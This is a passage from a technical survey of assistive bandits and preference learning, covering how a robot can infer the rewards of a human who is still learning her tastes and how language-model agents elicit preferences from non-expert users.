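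The fully informed human in the paperclip game also reported something other than her favourite when θ was 0.49. She gave up some immediate reward to show how strong her preference was. In the assistive bandit, the human gives up nothing by reporting, because the robot decides which arm to pull.

### When her choices take effect

The best demonstration depends on whether the human's choices take effect. Suppose she has pulled A and B many times and knows that they pay off about 80% and 40% of the time, and then A fails once. If the robot intercepts her choices, she loses no reward by switching to B, and the switch tells the robot that A failed. If the game carries out her choice, she loses 0.4 in reward on average by switching, and a single failure after so many pulls hardly affects what the robot should do later, so she should stay with A. Early in the game, one result can still change the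 robot's decisions, so reporting it may be worth the lost reward.

Chan and colleagues compare three modes of interaction:

- **Teleoperation.** The robot intercepts every suggestion, as in the assistive bandit above.
- **Turn-taking.** The human and the robot alternate. The robot has to act early, when it knows little, and she has to act late, when the best arm may already be clear and her errors only cost reward.
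- **Preemptive.** The robot moves first in each round, and either pulls an arm or lets her pull one. It can observe a choice only by letting her make it.

In the turn-taking and preemptive modes, every choice the robot sees is also carried out, so pure reporting is less attractive. Assistance still reduced the regret of the win-stay-lose-shift human in both modes, and more predictable strategies were still easier to assist.

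Chan's 2017 thesis contains an earlier version of the preemptive experiment, with four arms and 15 rounds. The table shows the average total reward over 100,000 simulated games. The best possible average is 10.25.

| Human's strategy | Alone | With a trained robot |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 8.48 | 9.94 |
| Best record, with 10% random choices | 9.19 | 9.42 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.24 | 9.38 |
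| Knowledge gradient | 10.17 | 10.25 |
| Gittins index | 10.25 | 10.25 |

The knowledge-gradient human chooses arms partly by how much one more pull would teach her. As in teleoperation, the win-stay-lose-shift human gained the most from assistance, and Chan found that the robot had learned to use her reactions in place of the reward. But she fell 0.31 short of the optimum, because each report used up a round and sometimes sent her to a bad arm. In this setting, the two humans who learned best were also the robot's best partners.

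The robots that Chan and colleagues trained for the preemptive mode tended to divide the game into three phases. The robot first pulled all the arms about equally often, so that the human could form a good estimate of each. It then let her choose and observed which arm she preferred. Finally, it pulled that arm for the rest of the game. Chan and colleagues call this pattern explore, observe, exploit. Robots trained for a fully informed human skipped the exploring phase, since she had nothing to learn.

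The best policy for tea or coffee has the same pattern, with one day of exploring and one of observing. In both games, the human's demonstration is most useful in the middle, after she has learned enough to have something to show and while the robot still has time to use it.

Equal exploration works in a bandit because each pull gives her evidence about only one arm. People often try things in combination, such as a new coffee with a new kind of milk. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who learns her tastes this way while a provider chooses which goods or bundles she tries. Some patterns of consumption reveal her preferences, but others sustain her mistakes or prevent her from learning at all. A robot in the exploring phase would then have to plan which things she tries together as well as how often she tries each one.

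### Learners whose strategy the robot doesn't know

Chan and colleagues name two main limitations. The bandit has no world state, so an arm's value doesn't depend on what happened before, and the simulated humans follow simple strategies that may not resemble real people's. The win-stay-lose-shift result also depends on the robot knowing the human's strategy, because her suggestion reveals the last reward only if the robot knows how she responds to rewards.

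Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, study an observer who sees only a learner's choices and doesn't know exactly how she makes them. They argue that without further information, the observer can recover her current beliefs about the rewards, but not the rewards themselves. Their method estimates how likely she is to choose each arm, then uses these probabilities to infer the difference between her estimates of the arms' means. It assumes that the probabilities depend, at least approximately, on her estimates and uncertainty in a known way.

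Suppose there are two arms, her uncertainty about each has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the probabilities follow the normal distribution. If she chooses A 84% of the time, she believes that A's mean is about 0.2 higher than B's. The calculation becomes unreliable as she settles on one arm, because a tiny error in the estimated probability then has a large effect. If she chooses A 99% of the time, the difference is about 0.47, and at 99.9% it is about 0.62. Petriconi and colleagues therefore apply the method only to rounds in which she is still exploring. They have tested it only in simulations.

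Learning well conflicts with demonstrating well when the observer wants to know the true rewards. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) prove a lower limit on the error in the observer's estimate of an arm's mean, whatever strategy the human uses to learn. The limit varies inversely with the square root of the number of times she pulls the arm, so halving the limit takes four times as many pulls. An efficient learner soon abandons bad arms, so her choices reveal little about how bad they are. This matters less to a robot that only has to find the best arm than to one that must also know how the others compare, perhaps because the best one will sometimes be unavailable.

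Recommender systems face a similar problem, because users often find out what they like from the recommendations themselves. Yao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, model a user who accepts or rejects one recommendation at a time and doesn't reveal how much she enjoyed it. She rejects an item only when her experience shows fairly clearly that another is better. A rejection is therefore more informative than an acceptance, which may mean only that she isn't sure yet. Their algorithm first lets her gather experience, and only later eliminates items she rejects. This is close to exploring and then observing, even though the system doesn't know exactly how willing she is to explore.

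Because the system can't see her rewards, it needs about five times as many recommendations, ignoring constants, to cut its chance of choosing the wrong item from 5% to 1%. A system that saw the rewards would need only about one and a half times as many. Yao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this faster growth without seeing the rewards.

*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from the same group, extends the idea to items described by features, where the user is learning weights much like those of the highway driver. The system offers her two items at a time and sees only which one she picks. Its regret over T rounds is guaranteed to grow no faster than roughly T^(1/2 + γ), where a larger γ means that she learns more slowly or explores more erratically. Ignoring constants, this bound after 10,000 rounds is about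 100 when γ is close to 0 and about 1,000 when γ is 0.25. If γ reaches 1/2, the bound grows in proportion to T and is no longer useful. The system doesn't need to know her learning algorithm, as long as she is learning.

The more recent *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) covers settings both with and without a world state. One of its models assumes only that the learner's average regret falls to zero over time. The other assumes that she is noisily optimal for her current estimate of the reward, which she keeps updating.

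A more realistic human may also have biases that experience doesn't remove. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulates a human who learns but dislikes risk. The robot knows the form of her bias and sees what kind of outcome each pull produced, but not how much she values it. In a game where the riskier of two arms was better, she earned 82.0 alone and 84.1 with the robot, compared with 100.4 for an unbiased learner. The improvement with the robot was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). In a game where the safer arm was better, her caution helped her, and the robot lowered her average from 161.4 to 159.2.

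### Experiments with people

The closest experiment with real people appeared at about the same time as the assistive bandit. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked 52 people to play a game with six slot machines and 30 pulls. The roles were reversed, so a software agent suggested a machine each time and the person decided which one to play. The agents calculated their suggestions from the rewards, so they didn't have to learn anything from the person's choices.

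People playing alone had an average regret of 23, and the best agent playing alone had 22. With that agent's suggestions, people did better than either. They switched to an agent's suggestion only about 4% of the time, about once per game, so the suggestions mostly affected what they chose later. A robot that serves someone unfamiliar drinks to change what she makes for herself may therefore have to wait a while to see a change.

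Pandya and colleagues also found that people explored in different ways, and they sorted the participants by hand into two groups. The 21 people in the first group tried nearly all of the machines and then settled on one or two. The other 31 kept exploring at about the same rate throughout. An observing robot could infer from the first group's late choices a good deal about what they had learned, but the second group's choices would be harder to interpret. People in the first group were more likely to get their best score with an agent that explored early and then settled, while more of the second group did best with one that mostly repeated what had worked. A robot in an assistive bandit would probably need to find out which kind of learner it was helping.

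*Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams* (2021) comes closer to the assistive bandit's division of information. People and an AI agent jointly selected slot machines for 1,000 steps at a time. The person saw every coin they earned, while the agent saw only 40% of them, so the agent still had some evidence of its own. Neither experiment required the robot to rely entirely on a person's choices to find out which option was best.

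## Reading demonstrations from a human who may be learning

A robot watching a woman choose drinks in her kitchen can see what she picks, but not how the drinks taste to her. It has to work out whether her choices show what she likes or only what she has concluded from the few drinks she has tried.

Suppose the coffee drinker's usual coffee is worth 0.5 to her every morning. An espresso is worth 1 if it tastes good and 0 if it doesn't. At the start, the robot considers every probability of a good espresso equally likely. She makes an espresso on Monday and her usual coffee on the next four mornings.

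In one reading, the robot assumes that she knows her taste and makes the better drink 90% of the time. Her choices that week then have a probability of 0.1 × 0.9⁴ if coffee is better and 0.9 × 0.1⁴ if espresso is better, a ratio of 729 to 1. The robot therefore gives espresso about a 0.1% chance of being the better drink.

The other reading is that she picks it given what she has tried so far. Suppose she had never tasted espresso before Monday, and since then has made whichever drink has the better average so far. The robot can infer from her return to coffee that Monday's cup was bad, but after one bad cup there is still a 25% chance that espresso is better on average. The later coffees give the robot no new information, because she would have made them after any bad first cup. After a hundred more mornings of coffee, a robot using the first reading is practically certain that she prefers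 coffee, while a robot using the second still sees a 25% chance that espresso is better.

### Why copying can fail for ever

In the assistive bandit, the simplest way to act on the first reading is to pull the arm the human has suggested most often. This keeps the total regret finite if she is noisily optimal, because her errors are independent of each other and the count averages them out. Chan and colleagues show that the probability of a wrong arm i matching or leading the best arm in the count after t rounds is at most

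exp(−t · (√f* − √fᵢ)²)

where f* and fᵢ are the probabilities that she suggests each of them. If she suggests the better of two arms 90% of the time, this is exp(−0.4t), or 1.8% after ten rounds and 0.03% after twenty.

One unlucky result can affect every later choice a learner makes, so her errors are not independent. Chan and colleagues prove that copying the human's suggestions can fail when she always suggests the arm with the best record so far. Their proof uses two arms, and she knows the value of only one. If she and the robot both choose that arm in the same round, they will choose it forever.

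Suppose espresso actually tastes good 80% of the time, so it is worth 0.8 on average. She makes no random errors, and the robot breaks ties in favour of her latest suggestion.

1. On the first morning she suggests espresso and the robot makes it. With probability 0.2 it tastes bad.
2. Espresso now has an average of 0, so on the second morning she suggests coffee. Each drink has one suggestion, and the tie goes to coffee.
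3. Coffee is worth 0.5, as always, so she suggests it again. It now leads by two to one, and the lead grows every morning.

She then loses 0.3 every morning from then on. The chance of this is at least 0.2, because a run of bad cups later could also cause it. On average, the pair therefore loses at least 0.06 a morning in the long run.

She would have made the same mistake without the robot, but a robot that kept exploring would have given her more espresso. After ten more cups, her average for espresso would have about a 97% chance of being above 0.5.

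*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* contains a result that seems to contradict this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is no world state, an observer who always predicts that the learner's last choice is the best one loses at most 1 more in total than she does. The result is useful only if her average regret falls to zero, and the coffee drinker's may not. Copying a learner is therefore reasonable when she would find the best option by herself, which is also when she least needs a robot.

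### What a wrong model costs

Chan and colleagues measured how badly a robot can misread a learner. They simulated humans choosing among four arms and calculated what the robot should believe about the arms after five choices, once using the correct model of the human's strategy and once assuming she was noisily optimal. The table shows the logarithm of the probability density that the robot's belief assigned to the true rewards. The prior scores zero, so a negative number means the robot would have had a better estimate without watching.

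| Human's actual strategy | Correct model | Assumed noisily optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Best record, with 10% random choices | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Noisily optimal | – | 1.55 |

The upper-credible-limit strategy favours arms that are either good or uncertain, and adds random noise. The wrong model did worst with this strategy, which is worrying because researchers have used it as a model of how people play bandits. Chan and colleagues mention only that the wrong model is worse than the prior for the best-record learner and the one who uses Thompson sampling, but their figures show that it is also worse for a learner who uses this strategy. Even with the correct model, five choices by a learner who uses either of the two noisier strategies reveal almost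 nothing about her rewards.

A misreading matters more once the robot acts on it. Chan and colleagues trained each robot for one kind of human, then paired every robot with every kind of human for games of 50 rounds. The next table shows how much total reward changed in some of these pairings, compared with having no robot.

| Human's actual strategy | Robot trained for her strategy | For a best-record learner | For a Gittins learner | For a noisily optimal human |
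|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best record, with 10% random choices | 2.13 | 2.13 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 3.75 | 0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.60 | 0.33 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 2.43 | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Noisily optimal | 1.46 | 0.24 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

The robot that assumed a noisily optimal human made four of the five learners worse off than they would have been alone. Assuming the wrong kind of learner was usually less harmful. In 16 of the 20 pairings where the robot expected a different kind of learner from the one it got, the pair did better than the same human did with the robot that expected her to know her reward. The exceptions can be serious, though, and the best-record learner gained only from the robot trained for her.

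Mistaking a learner for a noisily optimal human does more harm than the reverse. If the robot expects a best-record learner and the human is noisily optimal, the gain falls by 1.22, from 1.46 to 0.24. The opposite mistake lowers the result by 6.08, from a gain of 2.13 to a loss of 3.95. If these were the only two possibilities, the designer should use the robot trained for a learner whenever the probability that the human is learning is above 1.22/(1.22 + 6.08), or about 17%.

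These figures come from simulated humans and from robots whose training was imperfect, as the losses with the Gittins learner show. They also measure something different from the first table. The upper-credible-limit learner gained 1.28 from a robot with the wrong model, although that model gave the worst estimates of her rewards after five choices. To help her, the robot has to find a good arm, which it can do even if its estimates of the other arms are poor.

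### What exploration reveals

A learner can also reveal things that an expert can't. Someone who already knows she likes espresso best will make it every day, whether she likes it far more than tea or only slightly more. If someone still learning her tastes tries everything and gives up tea after two cups but cocoa only after twenty, she has probably shown that she likes tea much less than cocoa. Guo and colleagues point out that when Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning to AI researchers in 1998, he asked whether an observer could determine a reward by watching someone while they learn instead of afterward.

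For bandits, Guo and colleagues call this the inverse bandit problem. Their lower limit on the observer's average error, for an arm that the learner expects to pull n times, is

1/16 · min(1/√n, 1)

More precisely, for any bandit whose means lie between 1/4 and 3/4, there is another bandit such that every estimation method has at least this error on one of the two. With 100 pulls, this lower bound is only about 0.006. It applies even to an observer who sees the rewards, because nobody can learn an arm's mean from a few random rewards.

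Some learners reveal far less than this limit would allow. A learner who uses the explore-then-commit strategy pulls arms at random for a set number of rounds, then pulls the arm with the best record for the rest of the game. If that number grows more slowly than the length of the game, her average regret falls to zero as games get longer, so she learns well by the usual standard. But her random pulls don't depend on the rewards, and her final choice shows only which arm had the best record. Her pulls can reveal how much worse the other arms are only if the way she explores depends on the size of those gaps.

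Counting a learner's pulls isn't enough to estimate the arms' rewards precisely. In theory, a learner with near-minimal regret pulls an arm about log T/Δ² times in T rounds, where Δ is how far the arm's mean reward is below the best. An observer could solve for Δ, but the formula omits a constant that varies from arm to arm. Guo and colleagues show that the resulting error doesn't shrink however long the observer watches.

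Their own estimators use the moment when the learner gives up on an arm. One is for a learner who pulls the remaining arms in rotation and drops an arm when its record falls too far behind the best. Her margin of error after m rounds of rotation is

C = √(2 ln T / m)

and she drops the arm when its record is 2C below the best. At that moment the difference must be close to 2C, so the observer uses 2C as its estimate. In a game of 10,000 rounds, an arm that she drops after 200 rounds of rotation is about 0.61 worse than the best, and one that she drops after 800 is about 0.30 worse.

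The other estimator is for a learner who adds a margin to each arm's average reward so far and always pulls the arm with the highest total. An arm's margin shrinks as she pulls it more. When she switches from a bad arm back to the best one, their totals must be nearly equal, so their average rewards differ by about as much as their margins. Suppose the last such switch comes after 100 pulls of the bad arm and 2,500 of the best. The margins are then 0.43 and 0.09, and the observer concludes that the bad arm is about 0.34 worse.

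Apart from a logarithmic factor, both estimators' errors shrink as fast as the lower bound allows. The observer does almost as well as if it had seen every reward, but it must know the learner's strategy and the constants in her margins. If it knows only the strategy, it can still learn, for example, that one arm is twice as far behind the best arm as another.

People don't follow such tidy rules, and Guo and colleagues leave learners who choose at random for later work. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* covers one kind, a learner whose probability of choosing each option is proportional to exp(β × her current estimate of its reward). As her estimates converge, the observer can infer how much the options' rewards differ from how often she picks each one. If β is 2 and she picks A 73% of the time and B 27%, A's reward is higher than B's by about ln(0.73/0.27)/2, or 0.5. This works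 because she never stops choosing the worse option. If the observer can assume only that her average regret falls to zero, the same paper proves that it can't count on learning more than which option is best.

### Her estimate and her true reward

Petriconi and colleagues aim to recover the learner's own estimates of the arms, whether or not those estimates are right.

This makes little difference if she ends up with accurate estimates, but a large one for the coffee drinker after one bad espresso. Her average for espresso is 0, so she estimates that coffee is better by 0.5, when espresso is really better by 0.3. The robot needs her estimate to predict what she will make tomorrow, and the true values to know what would be best for her. If it recovers her estimate and treats it as her true reward, it will predict her choices perfectly but always serve her coffee, which is the worse drink for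 her.

The robot can do better if it also knows how much experience her estimate rests on. In the model of Petriconi and colleagues, rewards are normally distributed and she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Her uncertainty about an arm then depends on her prior, the noise in the rewards and which arms she has pulled, but not on what they paid. The observer can therefore calculate it. With independent priors and with prior and noise variances of 1, for example, the variance of her belief about an arm after n pulls is 1/(1 + n). Suppose the robot has recovered a difference of 0.5 in favour of coffee:

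- If she has had 24 coffees and one espresso, there is about a 25% chance that espresso is really better.
- If she has had 24 of each, the chance is about 4%.

The recovered difference is the same in both cases, but only the first gives the robot much reason to doubt it. This correction doesn't help if her experience was misleading. If she has drunk espresso only when she had a cold, the robot will accurately recover her low opinion of it but won't be able to tell from her choices that the cold caused it.

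The method also needs accurate estimates of how likely she is to choose each arm. In one set of simulations, Petriconi and colleagues get these by having the learner make a large batch of choices before each update to her beliefs. With four arms and 20 batches of 1,000 choices, their formula guarantees, with 95% confidence, that every estimated probability is within about 0.06 of the true one. A real person choosing drinks would let the taste influence her long before her thousandth choice. Petriconi and colleagues suggest that an observer could instead use the fact that beliefs change gradually from one choice to the next, which should require less data.

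### Misreading whether she is teaching

A robot can make a similar mistake about the human's intentions. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal human, who just does the task, with a pedagogic human, who chooses actions that teach. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is teaching.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and must work out whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass isn't allowed, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts at 50% and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed to 1/3, and a pedagogic robot to zero.

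If she was teaching, the literal robot has learned less than it could have. If she wasn't, and the grass is allowed after all, the pedagogic robot has ruled out the truth. Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game where the players share one payoff. Write U(H, R) for the payoff of a human H with a robot R, and use the subscripts L and P for literal and pedagogic:

U(H_P, R_P) ≥ U(H_P, R_L) ≥ U(H_L, R_L) ≥ U(H_L, R_P)

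The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is a best response to the pedagogic human, and the last because the literal robot is a best response to the literal human. The middle one holds because a pedagogic human, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. In the paperclip game, the four payoffs are 69.27, 69.27, 69.00 and 69.00. The robot loses nothing in this game by misjudging whether the human is pedagogic or literal, because it responds to her in the same way on either assumption.

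Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the paths people took across coloured tiles in Ho and colleagues' experiment. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse when people were only doing the task than the literal robot did when people were teaching. Even when people were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot identified the reward slightly less often than the literal one, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did better than the literal one with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly.

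Part of the explanation is that people who try to teach don't all do it the same way. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of the people asked to teach better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the others. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so real teachers must differ from the model in other ways too.

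Their theorem doesn't establish whether it is safer to assume that a human knows her reward or that she is learning it, because the middle inequality need not hold for that pair of assumptions. The best evidence comes from simulations like those of Chan and colleagues. It is also hard in practice to tell whether a human is teaching or learning. Ho and colleagues found that people who were showing a partner which tiles were safe visited a wider variety of them, and a learner who doesn't yet know which tiles are safe might do the same.

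### Checking a model of the human

Before relying on one model, the designer can fit both to the same choices. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, have the robot keep a joint belief over the reward parameter θ and the human's strategy, φ:

b′(θ, φ) ∝ π(a | s, θ, φ) · b(θ, φ)

In one simulation, a human points out a short screw and the robot has to sort the rest into short and long. Some users point to the longest screw that still counts as short, and others pick any short screw. Over repeated interactions, a robot that inferred each user's strategy made fewer errors than one that assumed a single strategy, even when 90% of users had the same strategy and the inferring robot wrongly started out considering both equally likely. In these simulations the user always knows θ. If the user is still learning θ, the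 robot also has to average over the rewards she might have received, because her choices depend on them.

This example applies the method to the coffee drinker's first week, using two models of her. In one, she knows her taste, and in the other, she is learning it, so she tries espresso first and then makes the drink with the better average. In both models, she makes the other drink by mistake 10% of the time. The table gives the probability each model assigned to her choice before she made it.

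| Morning | Her choice | Knows her taste | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Espresso | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Tuesday | Coffee | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Wednesday | Coffee | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Thursday | Coffee | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Friday | Coffee | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Multiplying down the columns gives 0.033 and 0.295. If the robot considered the models equally likely on Monday, it should now be 90% sure that she is learning and put the overall probability that espresso is better at about 22%. Almost all of the evidence came from the first three mornings. By Friday the predictions are nearly identical, so further weeks of coffee won't help the robot tell the models apart. A designer who compares the models only on average accuracy over a year could easily miss the difference. It is better to compare them morning by morning, especially early on and after anything new.

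Good predictions are still not enough. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict behaviour better and yet be worse for inferring what lies behind it. In their example, a person has one of two equally likely goals and takes one of three actions. Two models agree that she takes the first action with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3 if she has goal A. They differ about goal B:

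| | Second action, given goal B | Third action, given goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the data, goal A leads to the first action twice and the second action once, and goal B leads to the second action twice and the third action four times. Model 1 assigns these actions four times the probability that model 2 does, but it is worse at inferring the goals from them. Only the second action leaves any doubt about the goal, and model 1 gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after that action. Across the three observations of the second action, the true goals therefore have a joint probability of 1/8 (0.125) under model 1, compared with 4/27 (about 0.148) under model 2.

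The designer therefore also needs to test what the robot does with its conclusions. The true θ is usually unknown for real people, so the practical way is to simulate a range of plausible learners whose θ the designer has chosen, as Chan and colleagues did, and measure how much reward each gets with the robot. The range should include learners that none of the robot's models describe. Losey and O'Malley tested this by making some of their simulated users' actions completely random, and the robot with a joint belief still lost less reward than robots that assumed either of two extreme strategies.

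If the models still lead to different conclusions, the robot should avoid actions that are justified under only one of them. On Friday evening, coffee is the better choice for the next morning under both models, since an espresso is worth only 1/3 on average under the learning model after one bad cup. Whether to give away the espresso machine depends on the model, because espresso has a 0.1% chance of being the better drink under one and a 25% chance under the other. The robot should therefore make the coffee and leave the decision about the machine to her. Sometimes it can also find an action that is close to the best under either model, like making mostly staples in the paperclip game.

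Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) make a related argument for caution in *I Know What You Meant*. They consider someone who uses a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee. She wants to keep the cup upright but can't control the arm well enough, so she spills some. A robot that assumes she could have demonstrated any movement concludes that she wanted to spill it. They prove that, if the human is perfectly rational, a robot that overestimates the range of movements she could have demonstrated may become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it will at worst learn nothing. A robot makes a similar overestimate if it counts every drink a person hasn't tried as one she has rejected.

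Deferring to her also has a drawback. If the coffee drinker gave up on espresso after one bad cup, she will keep making coffee, and the robot can't learn from watching her whether she would have liked the next espresso.

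## Helping the human find out what matters before asking for a demonstration

The coffee drinker who gave up on espresso knew what she was judging, so a few good cups could change her mind. The desk owner, however, has never thought about posture. She would choose layout A however much or little posture mattered to her, so her demonstrations carry no information about how much it matters.

Layout B would be worth 3 more to her than A, so if the robot arranges ten more desks, copying A gives her 30 less reward in total than using B. Drawing her attention to posture before she demonstrates can recover up to 30 of that reward, but demonstrating A more carefully recovers none of it. The robot has to start this step because she can't decide to teach something she hasn't thought of.

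### A robot that stops asking too soon

In *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses this problem to object to CIRL. He imagines an AI that asks someone what she really wants. She answers "money", and when the AI asks if she is sure, she says yes. If the AI assumes that she knows her reward, it has no reason to ask anything more. It sets out to maximise money, and Armstrong expects a disaster.

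Armstrong's alternative is to assume that the human has a collection of partial models of the world, with clear preferences only in familiar situations. In ordinary life, having money goes together with being able to buy things and keeping other people's respect, so "money" is a reasonable shorthand. An AI that assumed this would test cases where she has money without the other two. It might ask how she would feel about having a lot of money if she couldn't buy anything and everyone despised her. Armstrong concedes that combining her answers into one reward may fail, but the AI would at least investigate further.

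A small calculation shows how much the robot's conclusion depends on whether it assumes that the person knows her reward. Suppose that 10% of people want only money and 90% also want respect. One robot assumes that the person knows her reward and that, if she wants respect, she has an independent 5% chance of forgetting to mention it at each question. A second robot doubts this. It assumes that 80% of the people who want respect don't have it in mind when they answer, and so always say "money" and "yes". The table gives each robot's probability that she wants only money.

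| Robot's assumption | Before asking | After "money" | After "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows her reward | 10% | 69% | 98% |
| She may not have respect in mind | 10% | 12% | 12% |

Suppose both robots can choose between two plans. An all-out pursuit of money is worth 100 to someone who wants only money and −100 to someone who also wants respect. A moderate plan is worth 50 to either. The trusting robot expects about 95.6 from the all-out plan. Even if her answer to Armstrong's test case were certain to be right, this robot would value it at only 3.3. The doubtful robot prefers the moderate plan and values the same answer at 6.1. If asking another question loses 5 in time and annoyance, only the doubtful robot asks it. If she does want respect, the trusting robot's plan leaves her 150 worse off than the moderate one.

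### How much of CIRL the argument defeats

Both robots in this example consider the same possible rewards and start with the same belief about what people want. They differ only in what they assume the person has in mind. The argument therefore counts against a robot being certain that she knows θ. Standard CIRL builds in that certainty, so it is the wrong model of this person. A designer can fix it by adding the set of features she has thought of to the hidden state, while keeping the shared reward and the robot's uncertainty about it. With k features there are 2ᵏ such sets (1,024 for ten features), so if her behaviour is fixed, the robot faces a POMDP with up to |S| · |Θ| · 2ᵏ hidden states.

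The repair answers only part of the objection. The robot can ask about respect only if Θ includes it, and a designer may overlook the same features as the user. Armstrong also thinks the true reward comes from synthesizing the user's partial models. If different ways of combining them give different rewards, the game has no fixed θ to score against, and a prior over what the user knows won't supply one.

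However, a robot can have good reason to keep questioning someone who knows her whole reward. She may want respect but think it too obvious to mention, in which case her "yes" is again weak evidence that she wants only money. She will probably mention respect if the robot asks what else matters. Someone who hasn't thought of respect will answer "nothing", so the robot needs some other way to bring it to mind.

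### Questions, examples and explanations

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, model how a conversation can do this. Each option x, such as a pair of hiking boots, has a value φ_f(x) for every feature f in a set F. The user has a target option x* in mind, and her preferred value for each feature is the value that the target has. However, at turn t she has a view on only some of the features. Call that set Vₜ. An expert user, whom most earlier work assumes, has Vₜ = F from the start and can answer any question. Here the set starts small and grows:

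Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ ∪ {features unlocked by the agent's message}

A feature's type determines what is needed to unlock it. The three types come from the economics of information, where they describe what a buyer needs to judge a product.

- A **search feature**, such as price or size, needs only a question, because she already knows what she prefers.
- An **experience feature** needs examples. She can tell what she likes when she sees it, but not before.
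- A **credence feature** needs an explanation. Few people can choose between viscose and lyocell, two similar fabrics, until someone tells them the difference.

Questions can unlock only search features, while examples and explanations can unlock other features too. At the end of the conversation, the human judges the agent's suggestions using only the features in her final set, so she may not recognise the right boots even if the agent finds them.

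Saracay and colleagues tested the idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. In each of ten rounds, a participant saw a question about one feature, such as the neckline or the material. She could answer it, ask for examples or ask for a technical explanation. After receiving help, she had another chance to answer.

No participant could state a preference on every feature immediately. Over the ten rounds, 44% of participants asked for both examples and explanations, and 56% asked for only one of the two. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of cases where they had asked for an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature was of the same type for everyone, so a designer can't choose one set of features to explain to all users.

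The measure of success was lenient because it counted any written answer as a preference. Some people might write something the second time even if the examples had taught them nothing, and the choice blindness experiments showed how fluently people can justify a choice they never made. Each question also named its feature, so the participants knew they could have a preference about necklines, whereas the desk owner doesn't know that about posture.

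### How language models do with such users

The same researchers built a benchmark with 100 simulated shoppers each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper's target is an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. On average, a clothes shopper starts with a view on about 4 of the 37 features that apply to her target. An agent built on a language model talks to her for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. She picks one, and the pair succeeds if it is the target.

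Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received the full preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to talk to these shoppers. None of the five models tested did better than 56% for any kind of product. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question and 27.7% with shoppers who sometimes needed examples or explanations, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the need for that extra help.

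The agents asked plenty of questions, but none of the models offered explanations unprompted, so the features that needed one stayed locked. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine questions per conversation, although a fifth of them asked the shopper to confirm something she had already made clear. The agents' descriptions of example items also tended to repeat features the shopper already knew about. Replacing these descriptions with complete ones raised the share of features that GPT-4.1 mini's shoppers had a view on by the end from 44% to 61%, and the success rate from 36% to 46%.

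A benchmark whose users already know their preferences would point a designer towards a different remedy. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 21 models could discover how simulated users wanted problems explained. The models asked an average of only 1.42 questions, although they had five turns. Those users could answer whatever the model asked, so asking more was a sensible way to improve. But more questions may not help someone who has no view yet.

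Saracay and colleagues acknowledge assuming that a single message is enough to unlock a feature and that users never forget or revise a preference. Both simplifications make the simulated shoppers easier to help than real people. The shoppers are also designed to follow the model, so the benchmark measures how well agents deal with such users but doesn't test whether people resemble them.

The fixed target matters more here because every preferred value comes from x*, so the agent can uncover preferences but never alter them. The benchmark also treats a past purchase as the right answer, even if the customer overlooked something when buying. If the desk owner had bought layout A, the model would treat A's poor posture score as the one she prefers.

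### Finding the gaps in a demonstration

If the robot already has some demonstrations, it can use them to find features to ask about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses the variance in a person's demonstrations to detect which features she neglected, and a language model to filter out features irrelevant to the task. The robot then explains which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

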